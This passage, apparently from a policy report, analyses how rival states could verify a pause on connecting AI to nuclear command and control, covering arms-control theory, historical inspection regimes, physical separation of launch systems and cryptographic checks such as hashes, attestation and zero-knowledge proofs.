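*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and rivals should be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could let inspectors in and prove that it is complying. They ask why states so often refuse to do that.

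They argue that a state will comply only if the chance of being caught is high enough to outweigh the gains from cheating. If the rival's satellites and spies make detection likely enough, the two can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the state has to admit inspectors, who may learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. The deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more openness than that limit allows, no deal is possible.

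The minimum comes from a condition that can be written as:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance of catching a violation in each period, and λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds. G is the cheater's gain from success, compared with what it would get if caught. k is the cost of the secret work, and S is the total value the two sides gain from a deal. The discount factor δ, which makes future benefits count slightly less, is close to 1, so an example can leave it out.

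With invented values of S = 10 and G = 40, the rival needs at least a 22% chance of catching secret missile work that costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success per period. If software costs almost nothing to add and has a 20% chance of success, the required chance of detection rises to 75%.

The result also depends heavily on the gain, G. If G were 5 instead of 40, the software condition would hold without monitoring. A hidden warning classifier might give a state only a small advantage, while hidden software that could locate every enemy submarine would give it a huge one. By this reasoning, a warning pause could tolerate weaker checks than a tracking pause. But the model assumes that a successful cheater reveals its new weapon to gain bargaining power. A state might have no reason to reveal a warning classifier, so a warning pause may need more monitoring than the model implies.

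In the model, if inspections exposed nothing useful to an enemy, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, but American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt.

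Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such large ships. An agreement on air and land forces would have required inspectors, and they never reached one. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have shown how weak its forces were, and France might then have doubted British promises to defend it.

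During the Cold War, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on narrower inspections that protected more of their secrets.

These arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but that share doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Politics may also matter more than it does in the model. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

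The two studies also give different reasons why talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 but similar talks succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing physical difference between missiles and space rockets. The second explanation gives less reason to hope that better sensors will make a coupling pause verifiable, because a sharper photograph doesn't help when the permitted and forbidden systems look identical.

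NC3 is an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off because inspecting it for AI could expose so many other secrets. An inspector could learn which radio links reach the submarines, where commanders would go in a war, who takes over if the leader dies, and which old computers an intruder could disable. This knowledge could help an enemy prevent retaliation, which would undermine the second-strike capability that the pause may exist to protect.

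The AI is also sensitive. An enemy with a copy of a missile-warning classifier could try thousands of decoys against it in a laboratory until one fooled it, whereas knowing how many missiles a state has does not make those missiles fail.

### Fear of spying and demands for proof

The trade-off may get worse as negotiations continue. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, leaving doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stronger proof. That requires more intrusive inspections, which make the first state more afraid of espionage. Better AI analysis doesn't necessarily help. It can detect more violations, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data, including data a rival has stored for years.

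Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. Designers would state in advance what the system can reveal, then test how much leaks when a rival asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other intelligence. The inspected state could check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Daley also wants experts whom both sides trust to test ways of cheating, so that opponents cannot treat every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not break it. He says it is conjecture that monitoring of advanced computing can be filterable against a hostile state.

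His example is a US–Chinese agreement to declare large AI training runs in advance. Such runs use thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and buildings that are hard to hide, and this evidence appears before the model is finished. None of this applies to installing a trained model on a military server. The same problem limits Baker's argument, described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, that AI verification may be manageable if it focuses on chips.

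The loop should carry over, and it will probably be stronger because the secrets are more dangerous. In Iraq, the closest historical match, American demands for access and Iraqi resistance continued until the war. But the loop is not inevitable. In the INF talks, both sides accepted less access than Washington had first demanded.

Daley's remedy is harder to apply to nuclear command. A training agreement can rest on one number, the amount of computation, which monitors might confirm without learning what the model was for. No single number can show that a warning network contains no new AI. Even simple, repeated confirmations could leak information, because a missed one might reveal when the network is down for maintenance. A ban on giving AI launch authority is more promising, because the parties could narrow it to whether a particular computer can send a launch order.

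Daley warns that a country expecting a decisive lead in AI has little reason to accept monitoring. Nuclear rivals that both have a second-strike capability may have more reason to bargain, because they share an interest in preventing accidents.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A state might want to show its rival that its nuclear command contains no AI, that the AI it contains cannot launch a weapon, or that people actually make the decisions. Evidence for one of these claims may be useless for another, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

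To show that no AI is present, a state would need a complete list of its NC3 computers and software, and its rival would need a way to look for anything missing from the list. However many computers inspectors found clean, one undeclared program elsewhere would make the claim false. The claim is probably already false for the United States. Specialists at the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop broadly agreed that AI is present in parts of NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Washington could claim at most that it had added no *new* AI, and inspectors could check that only against a baseline.

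Whether AI can launch a weapon depends on its connections and permissions, so inspectors might not need to examine the model if they could establish that its output cannot reach the launch equipment without a human action. Engineers could test this by making the software recommend a launch and confirming that no order follows. The test would miss an undeclared second connection, or one that commanders switch on only in a crisis, as operators of the Soviet Perimeter system reportedly do.

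Whether officers or their software make the decisions depends on how the officers behave. Suppose a command runs 100 exercises in which its software recommends a response to a false warning, and the officers accept the recommendation 95 times. Although a human approved every action, the software made most of the decisions. Useful evidence would include how often officers disagreed with the software, how long they took and whether they looked at the original sensor data. A state would hesitate to share such records because a rival would learn from them how to deceive its officers. Even the state's own commanders could not fully rely on the records. Shanahan cautions that exercises are crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

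A state can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a force without AI could still have older automation that left its officers nothing to judge.

Governments have mostly promised human control, which is the hardest of the three to check. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcing the principle. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recognises that international limits on AI are hard to verify and recommends managing the risks through self-imposed limits. A state could run the exercises described above for its own safety, and that might prevent an accident, but it would not reassure a rival if the results were kept secret.

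### Slow adoption and the traces it leaves

Coupling may be slower and harder to hide than the argument so far has assumed. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the pace of AI matters less than how fast armed forces can absorb it. Armed forces gain an advantage from a new technology mainly by building it into training, doctrine and daily routines, which takes years. Commercial AI also comes with testing practices and standards that are partly public.

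This kind of adoption should leave traces, because a command that relies on new software has to pay for it, hire contractors, train operators and rewrite procedures. A foreign analyst could learn a good deal about American plans from the Defense Innovation Unit's call for threat-analysis software and General Cotton's testimony to the Senate.

China and Russia publish much less, so the United States would reveal more in this way than it learned. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside. They find that the United States saw its openness as a disadvantage in the Cold War. It therefore favoured inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted.

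Budgets and contracts are also better at revealing a large programme than at showing that none exists. They would rarely reveal that engineers had retrained a classifier or sent its output to one more office. More seriously, a pause that covered only nuclear command would still allow conventional forces to do the slow part of adoption: buying the software, training thousands of officers to use it and writing the doctrine. In a crisis, a commander who already trusted the system might need only a new network connection to use it for nuclear decisions.

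## Checking with declarations, inspections and physical separation

Satellites, intercepted signals and contract notices cannot show whether a rival has connected a particular program to its nuclear forces, so the rival would have to supply some of the evidence itself. It could hand over documents, let foreigners watch its staff at work, admit inspectors, or rearrange its equipment so outsiders can check it more easily.

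### Declarations, doctrine and test standards

A declaration would set the baseline for a pause. For each system the pause covers, the host would say what the system does, whether it uses machine learning, who receives its output, and what a person must do before the output has any effect. One entry might describe a classifier that labels possible missile plumes and sends the labels only to duty officers, two of whom must compare them with radar data before they have any effect. The host would then report changes, such as a new recipient.

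US and Soviet negotiators developed a similar system for missiles in the 1980s. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parties regularly exchanged data on every item a treaty limited, followed each item until its elimination, and checked a selection of the entries. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but it simplifies later disputes. If the other side finds an AI system missing from the list, it does not have to argue about what the host meant by "human control".

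The list could also help an attacker. Mayhew and colleagues warn that detailed data on missiles makes them easier to target, and a list of warning and command systems would be at least as useful to an enemy. The host could name functions and roles but leave out locations and network details, though a vaguer list is easier to falsify.

Omissions from a declaration are harder to find than false entries. Until 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, mostly inspected what governments had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, it gave the agency access "any time, anywhere" to check that its declaration was complete. A state that is keeping its weapons would not give inspectors such access to its nuclear command.

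Current public statements are too general to serve as a baseline. Admiral Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission, but that does not show which systems use them or whether any of those systems carry nuclear warnings or orders. Russia told a treaty conference that spring that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their nuclear command systems.

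States could also exchange doctrine and test standards. Su and colleagues suggest national declarations on AI integration and common standards for safety and performance. They note that India has already published the outline of its command structure, in which only a political council can authorise nuclear use and an executive council advises it. In a fuller exchange, states would set out who must approve each step and what tests a warning system must pass before it enters service.

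Such documents show the rules, but officers may ignore those rules and leaders may suspend them in a crisis. The documents are useful mainly because they give observers something to compare with what they see, and force both sides to define words like "approve". Hosts would probably share their test methods but not the scores, since a rival could use the scores to work out what a warning system tends to miss.

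### Watching people complete each step

A host could invite observers to an exercise to show that its staff follow the written procedure. It would feed a simulated warning into a command post, and the observers would watch officers compare sensor readings, hold their conferences, compose an order and send it to a launch crew at a disconnected console. The observers would learn most if they could pick a step at random, ask the officer there to do nothing, and see whether the process stopped.

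This would be good evidence that the equipment in the room needs a person at that step, but poor evidence of how the officers use their judgment, because the host writes the script and the officers know that foreigners are watching.

*Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) proposes a demonstration that requires less trust in the host. Russia, which fears that American interceptors in Europe could stop its long-range missiles, would station a ship near Hawaii during a test and measure the interceptor's top speed with its own instruments. Observers in a command post have no comparable instrument, because the host supplies everything on the screens.

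The host could hide details such as reaction times by using a replica command post and an artificial scenario, but the exercise proves less the more the replica differs from the real post.

### Managed access to selected sites

Managed access is inspection under rules that let the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. Acton and colleagues propose such rules for American and Russian warhead storage sites that the owner says are empty. The two governments would agree on the sites and exchange diagrams of them. Inspectors would arrive within sixty days and have up to twelve hours to inspect. The host could cover sensitive objects beforehand, but not warhead containers. The inspectors could ask the host to open any of those containers, and could use radiation detectors to confirm that the covered objects held no nuclear material.

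This arrangement is possible because radiation detectors work through a cover. Under similar rules in a command post, inspectors could count cabinets, trace cables and compare the equipment with the declaration, but no detector would show whether a covered computer was running a neural network. Managed access therefore works better for checking how computers are connected than for checking what they compute.

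An exercise by Britain and Norway showed how badly such a visit can go. In 2007 the two countries began the UK-Norway Initiative, a research partnership on how to verify that a state is dismantling nuclear warheads. Their working paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), describes the exercise, held in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. British staff played the nuclear-armed country of Torland, and Norwegians played inspectors from Luvania.

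The hosts had instructions to put security first and to wait for requests. They withheld the building plans, would not discuss how the warhead containers were made, and described the building so ambiguously that the inspectors misunderstood its function. The inspectors could not identify possible routes for diverting material, and did not know enough about the containers to judge whether the seals would work. Fire and explosives rules also reduced the time the inspectors had.

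The hosts' instructions partly explain this failure, and the two governments did not give up on managed access. They concluded that foreigners can enter sensitive nuclear sites without compromising national security, but that both sides must first agree on exact procedures, which they expected to require several visits, long discussions and the consent of safety regulators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, which showed how easily participants can lose confidence in the process.

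A command post would probably be harder to inspect than the building in the 2010 exercise, because a single hidden cable can carry data. The post's equipment also changes more often. Mayhew and colleagues note that inspection protocols generally ban whatever they do not expressly allow, so inspectors might have no right to examine a device that entered service after the negotiations ended.

### Interviews and protected reporting

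Staff know things that inspectors cannot learn by tracing cables, such as whether officers rely on summaries from an undeclared AI tool. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses drawing on this knowledge through whistleblowers and through interviews, in which employees may reveal a violation by accident. To protect secrets, interviewers would keep to a narrow set of agreed questions. Employees could also read some of their employer's claims in confidence. Applied to nuclear command, this would let a duty officer read the declaration for her own post, and she would know at once if it was false.

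*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. It proposes interviews on neutral ground, reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance, and guarantees of asylum. That rating is for AI development and is too optimistic for nuclear command. If an officer talked to foreign inspectors without permission, the government would treat the officer as a spy, and it would see an offer of asylum as an attempt to recruit spies.

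Still, insiders would be especially valuable here. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that states may be unable to gather intelligence inside a rival's military facilities, and that the possibility of whistleblowing deters violations. The deterrent is strongest when a violation needs many people's help. Officers could instead report to an inspector in their own government, who would pass a summary to the other side. This would be less threatening, but that government could suppress the summary.

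An absence of reports from staff would prove little, because they may be frightened or coached, and many know only their own part of the system. A false accusation could also do serious damage if the host could disprove it only by revealing secrets.

### Challenge inspections

In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared site. In a challenge inspection, they visit a place where the forbidden item should not be but one party suspects it is. Mayhew and colleagues give the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows these visits to facilities outside the routine schedule. In a comparison of 31 arms control agreements, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) says that how well a treaty deters cheating depends partly on whether inspections are automatic or must be requested.

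Surprise helps inspectors less with software than with missiles, because the host could delete a program while the inspectors waited at the gate. Undeclared equipment takes longer to remove, so a challenge inspection would be more likely to find a forbidden physical connection than a forbidden program, especially if staff had told the inspectors where to look.

A host with no time to prepare is likely to cover almost everything, so the British and Norwegian partners doubted that ad hoc visits would be of much use for verification.

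The number of visits is a political question. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Governments would probably allow even fewer visits to nuclear command posts. They might insist on a right to veto visits, as Acton and colleagues propose for the empty warhead stores, but frequent vetoes would probably destroy the agreement.

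### Keeping AI physically apart from the launch chain

A host could make inspections easier by arranging its equipment so that AI cannot reach the launchers. The Arms Control Association recommends keeping AI used in early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. It also calls for automated "tripwires" or "firebreaks" that would block escalation without human approval. If these were software, a rival would have to trust that software too, which is an argument for physical barriers where possible.

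The simplest barrier is an isolated network, which has no cable or radio link to any other. Where some data has to cross, engineers can use a one-way link, typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. Nothing can travel back because the receiving end cannot send. With a manual step, a person carries information between two unconnected systems, for example by reading it from one screen and typing it into another terminal.

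A command post could combine all three. Radar data would pass through a one-way link to an isolated network, where an AI system would classify it without being able to alter the radar. The results would appear on a screen, and to act on them, an authorized officer would have to walk to a separate terminal, connected only to the launch network, and enter a message by hand. Another one-way link could send missile readiness data from the launch network to the planners. The direction of each link is crucial, because a one-way link from the AI system to the launch network would still let the AI system's output reach that network.

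Separation on this scale would rule out some uses that commanders want. For example, the message-routing AI that General Neuman described would have to work inside the network that carries launch orders. The manual step also would not stop an officer from copying whatever the AI recommends.

### Why a physical step is easier to prove than an absence

Suppose a warning and command network has 3,000 computers, and launch orders can enter it only through 20 terminals with four cables each. Inspectors would have to examine all 3,000 computers to establish that no AI is present, and the next software update could make their findings out of date. They could establish that a person must enter each order by tracing the 80 cables from the terminals, then seal the cabinets and return later to check the seals.

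The numbers are invented and make the method look better than it is. It is easy to prove that a manual step exists but harder to prove that no route bypasses it, because inspectors would again have to show that something is absent, such as a hidden terminal or radio. But they would only have to search equipment that can communicate with a launcher, whereas AI could be running on almost any computer.

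Checking every launch path would be harder. The United States sends its orders over several channels at once, and no navy would admit inspectors to a missile submarine on patrol, though inspectors might examine the crew's procedure in port. A backup system such as Russia's Perimeter would leave a gap in the checks unless its owner declared it.

Inspectors tracing cables would also learn how the network is laid out. Designers could limit this by giving new launch terminals few connections and putting them in a separate room. Experts at a 2011 UK-Norway Initiative workshop discussed building facilities specifically for warhead inspections, because the existing ones were not designed for inspectors, but noted that the cost might be prohibitive. The United States is already replacing much of its command equipment, so adding a separate room now might cost less than rebuilding later.

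### Information barriers

An information barrier gives inspectors the answer to an agreed question without showing them the measurement behind it. A sensor takes a full reading, a processor compares it with a threshold, and the inspectors see only whether the object passed or failed.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA spent six years, from 1996 to 2002, designing such a system in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium from weapons programmes while its form and exact composition stayed secret. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, an account by the head of the IAEA's office for the project, says that the partners first looked for a measurement that could not pick up any secrets, and found none. They settled instead on three questions, to be answered behind a barrier:

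- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Does it hold at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as American and Russian weapons do?
- Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed minimum?

Gamma-ray measurements would answer the first two questions, and the third would also need a count of neutrons.

The partners chose not to verify that an object was a warhead or part of one, because that would have put more secrets at risk. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* explains that inspectors may be able to spot a fake weapon but may have no way to confirm a real one without opening it and seeing its design.

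In its final report, the working group found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections. Shea blames the project's end on the Bush and Putin administrations, which were less interested in it than their predecessors. Mayhew and colleagues agree that political momentum faded but add that the partners had not settled how to authenticate the equipment and had addressed only plutonium. They also report that no treaty has yet used such a system.

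Authentication is difficult because the host worries that the device will leak secrets, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to pass everything. Both want to be the last to examine the device before use.

The UK-Norway Initiative tried to solve this by designing a device jointly. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners worked without secret weapons data. They built a portable, battery-powered unit from commercial parts to check whether the ratio of the two plutonium isotopes was above a threshold. They tested it in autumn 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of several hundred grams, and tested an improved version on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote the software in two programming languages, one much closer to machine code, to learn which was easier to authenticate.

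The device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the partners had still not worked out how to interpret a pass or a fail for an unknown object in a working facility. Their 2015 paper calls the device a research tool. Participants in the 2011 workshop had also raised the initialisation problem, which is how inspectors can know that an object entering the system is what the host claims.

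Both projects could measure a physical property, because plutonium emits characteristic gamma rays. A neural network has no comparable signature, so these designs cannot show whether a machine contains AI. A barrier might work better for checking wiring. A device could send a test signal into one cabinet, look for it in another, and report only whether a connection exists. The parties would still have to agree that nobody had tampered with the device.

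Inspectors could also use software fingerprints to compare the host's software with a declared copy. The initialisation problem would remain, because a match would not rule out a forbidden function already in the declared copy.

The Trilateral partners sized their samples on the rough assumption that a breakout with about 1% of the monitored material could signal a strategic change. A pause on connecting AI to strategic forces has no equivalent threshold, because one program in the right place could be enough to matter strategically.

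### Checking readiness instead of numbers

Most nuclear treaties limit how many weapons a state has. Proposals to take missiles off alert would instead leave the missiles in place but make them slower to fire. These proposals are the closest precedent for a coupling pause, which would also limit the condition of the forces rather than their number. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) used the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm to illustrate the risk of a mistaken launch in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*. A decade later, Blair estimated in *De-alerting Strategic Forces* that the United States and Russia each kept about a third of their strategic arsenals on alert, with hundreds of missiles able to launch within a few minutes.

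The options differ in how easily a rival could check them. Satellites could see heavy barriers on top of silo lids. If the owner removed the warheads, inspectors could monitor the storage site. If it removed guidance parts or batteries, inspectors would need to look inside the missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) favours a faster step called safing, in which a maintenance crew sets a switch in the silo that blocks a launch. It notes that the United States has done this before and could do it again quickly. But a safed missile looks the same from above as one that is ready to fire.

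Turning off an AI connection in software is like safing a missile because both are quick to do and invisible from outside. Removing the network hardware and storing it under seal elsewhere is more like removing a warhead, because putting it back takes time and a broken seal would give warning. But warheads are scarce and hard to replace, while a state could buy another network card for very little. A rival would therefore learn more from seals on the terminal's connections than from seals on the removed parts.

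De-alerting could also make a pause on connecting AI to nuclear forces less urgent. If a missile takes a day to prepare for launch, officers have a day to discover that an AI warning was false. That benefit doesn't depend on knowing what software the other side uses.

The table below matches each measure to the three claims a state might want to prove.

| Measure | No AI present | AI cannot launch | People decide |
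|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Set the baseline but prove nothing alone | Identify the steps to inspect | Describe people's roles only |
| Doctrine and test standards | No | Show the rules, not the equipment | Show the rules, not the practice |
| Observed exercises | No | Good evidence for the equipment on show | Weak, because the host stages them |
| Managed access | Weak, because inspectors see machines but not programs | Good evidence at the sites they visit | No |
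| Interviews and protected reporting | Useful if staff know and dare to speak | Useful for finding hidden connections | Most direct evidence, but unreliable |
| Challenge inspections | Weak, because software is quick to delete | Useful against undeclared equipment | No |
| Physical separation | No | Strongest evidence, if it covers every launch path | Shows that a person must act, not that the person thinks |
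| Information barriers | No known way to measure it | Possible for testing connections | No |
| Missiles off alert | No | Delays any launch, with or without AI | Gives people more time |

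## Checking with cryptography and trusted hardware

An inspector in a command post can count the computers and trace the cables but can't see which programs are running. Cryptography can help by letting a state make certain claims about its software that a rival can check without seeing the software. But most of these checks rely on equipment to report accurately, and none can detect a computer that the state hasn't declared.

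### Hashes, commitments, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The American standard SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two people can confirm that they hold identical copies of a 200-gigabyte model by comparing 64 characters. The hash doesn't show what the model does, and a retrained model gets a new hash even if it behaves almost identically.

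A commitment is a sealed declaration that its maker can open later. A simple version combines the message *m* with a long random number *r* and publishes the hash of both:

C = H(r, m)

A rival who doesn't know *r* cannot work out the message, even by hashing every program it suspects and looking for a match. To open the commitment, the owner hands over *r* and *m*, and the rival recomputes the hash. The owner cannot swap in a different message, because the hash would no longer match.

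A state can commit to thousands of items at once with a Merkle tree. It seals each item as above, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To open one item out of 4,096, the state reveals that item and 12 hashes. The rival can then confirm that the item was in the original set and learns nothing about the other 4,095.

Attestation is a signed statement by a computer's hardware about the software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in a chip, which records a hash of each piece of software as the computer starts. An inspector sends a new random number each time, and the chip signs it together with the recorded hashes, so the owner can't replay an old answer. The inspector still has to trust the chip to rely on the signature.

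A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Anna might want to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour. Computers can prove much more complicated statements, such as that a sealed program produced a certain output from a certain input.

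### Checking a software baseline

These tools could be combined to check a baseline, here for an invented network of 3,000 computers:

1. The host lists its nuclear command computers by number, without locations, and hashes the software on each one, including the settings of any AI model.
2. It combines these hashes in a Merkle tree and gives the other side only the final hash.
3. On the day of an inspection, each side commits to a random number. Both then open their commitments and combine the numbers to choose which computers to inspect, so neither side controls the choice.
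4. The host opens the entries for those computers inside a trusted device, which also hashes the software each computer is running.
5. The device compares the two hashes and displays only "match" or "no match", like the information barriers designed for warheads. Showing the hashes themselves could help an attacker, who might recognise a commercial operating system with a known flaw.
6. Before any update, the host commits to the new version and records what has changed.

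Random sampling would catch widespread cheating. If 30 of the 3,000 computers run undeclared software, a sample of 300 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. But if only one computer does, the chance falls to 10%, and inspectors would have to check 2,850 computers to raise it to 95%.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply similar arithmetic to AI data centres in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They calculate that 3,200 random checks would detect misreporting with 96% probability if 0.1% of the records were false. Random checks are useful when an operator has to falsify many records to hide a large job. They are less useful for detecting AI in a warning network, because a state could connect it by changing a single computer.

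A match is good evidence of compliance only if all of the following are true:

- **The list is complete.** An undeclared computer has no entry, so inspectors can never choose it.
- **The original software was acceptable.** This is the initialisation problem again, since a match shows only that nothing has changed.
- **The hash covers everything relevant.** It must include configuration files and the small programs inside components such as network cards.
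- **The device is honest.** Whichever side built it, the other has reason to distrust it, as with the devices for checking warheads.
- **The computer is honest.** The device must be able to read what is really running, and not a clean copy kept for inspections.
- **The software stays in place.** The host must not be able to restore the declared version just before inspectors arrive.
- **The hash function is sound.** Neither side may know a secret way to forge a match.
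- **No AI output arrives by another route.** Officers could receive it from an unlisted computer or on paper.

A jointly designed device and seals on the cabinets would make some of these assumptions safer. Cryptography does not help show that the list is complete, so checking this would depend on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and searches for hidden equipment.

The problem of computers giving false results has no close parallel in missile inspections. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the missile's own warheads. A hash is an equally objective measurement, but the inspectors' device depends on a computer that the host controls.

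### Whether either side could trust the chips

Attestation would be the easiest way to find out what a computer is running, but the necessary hardware has a poor security record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025, notes that individual researchers with little money have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. It cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a flaw in the hardware itself after the chip leaves the factory.

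Rival governments would also worry about sabotage during design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 survey from Oxford that concluded that no single way of checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now. But it quotes an earlier judgment that the strictest level of auditing, which adds hardware attestation and destructive tests on sample chips, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Many older computers in the American nuclear network probably have no attestation chip.

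Cankaya and colleagues propose a design that does not need a chip both sides trust. A device on the cables leaving a data centre would hash everything that passes, and the inspecting side would receive only the hashes. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without computing, would let each side watch the other's equipment without interfering. The owner would keep the original data and, when challenged, replay it in a jointly secured facility to show that it came from a declared job. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but nobody has built one yet. The design also assumes that guards or sensors can rule out any other connection to the outside.

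A similar device could record what passes between an AI system and the officers who use it. A command post has far fewer cables than a data centre with 100,000 chips, so the engineering might be simpler. However, answering a challenge would mean putting real warning data into a facility that the rival helps to guard.

Small hidden messages are another difficulty. Cankaya and colleagues think it is probably futile to try to stop every hidden bit from leaving a data centre. They accept some leakage because stolen models and most other useful results are much larger than a few bits. But in a warning system, a single bit could mean "attack" or "no attack".

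### What a warhead passport could do for software

A baseline must stay useful through years of updates. Warheads pose a similar record-keeping problem because they move between sites and need regular maintenance. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describes a tracking system developed with Daniil Zhukov for the United States and Russia. Each warhead has a secret "passport" with an entry for every event. Each entry records the time, place, status, parts, operation and people responsible, along with the hash of the previous entry.

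The system works in three steps:

1. **Setup.** The two governments agree on rules, such as where warheads may go and how long a journey may take, and program them into a form that a computer can check. They also exchange commitments to the starting record of every warhead.
2. **Update.** When a warhead moves or goes in for maintenance, its owner writes a new entry and sends the other side a commitment to it, with a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the rules. The other side checks the proof immediately but doesn't learn where the warhead is, or even which warhead it is.
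3. **Challenge.** At agreed intervals, each side picks some of the other's old commitments and asks to see particular fields, such as the location. The owner reveals those fields and proves that they belong to the original entry.

The rules allow for accidents. If a blizzard delayed a Russian train beyond the permitted time, Russia could not prove that the journey followed the rules. It would instead mark the entry as an exception and explain what happened, and the United States could accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission.

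Each entry uses both SHA-256 and a Russian standard hash, so neither government has to rely on the other's cryptography, and a forger would have to break both. Using these hashes makes the proofs slow to produce, since hashes designed for zero-knowledge proofs can need over 100 times fewer steps. In tests, each update took about 4 minutes to prepare and another 33 minutes to prove. The other side could check the 384-byte proof in under 25 milliseconds. Perry calculates that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take up about 22 gigabytes. At 37 minutes per update, producing 10,000 a day would keep about 260 of the test computers running constantly.

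Software in a nuclear command system could have a passport too. Each entry would give the current version's hash, what the software does, who receives its output and who approved the change. The rules could follow the compromise suggested earlier for updates, allowing retraining but forbidding new functions and recipients. Because each entry would contain the hash of the one before, a state caught with an undeclared system could not rewrite its records to add the system to the baseline.

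The incentive to keep honest records does not carry over from warheads to software. The warhead entries would come from the national databases that both countries already use to manage their warheads. Perry argues that both have strong reasons to keep these accurate, since a lost warhead could fall into the wrong hands and foreign satellites might expose a false entry. A state that secretly copies a program loses nothing, and no satellite can see the copy. The zero-knowledge proof cannot replace the missing incentive, because it shows only that the entries follow the rules, not that they are true. Even for warheads, Perry expects on-site inspections to remain necessary.

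The rules would also be harder to write for AI than for warheads. A computer can check that a warhead's location is on a list of permitted sites. It can also check that a program is still listed as a "missile-warning classifier", but it cannot check that the program does nothing else after being retrained.

### Six layers for large-scale AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* examines a different task, checking rules on AI that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. It identifies six largely independent layers of evidence. Each could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheater might have to defeat several at once.

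| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 | Work left |
|---|---|---|---|
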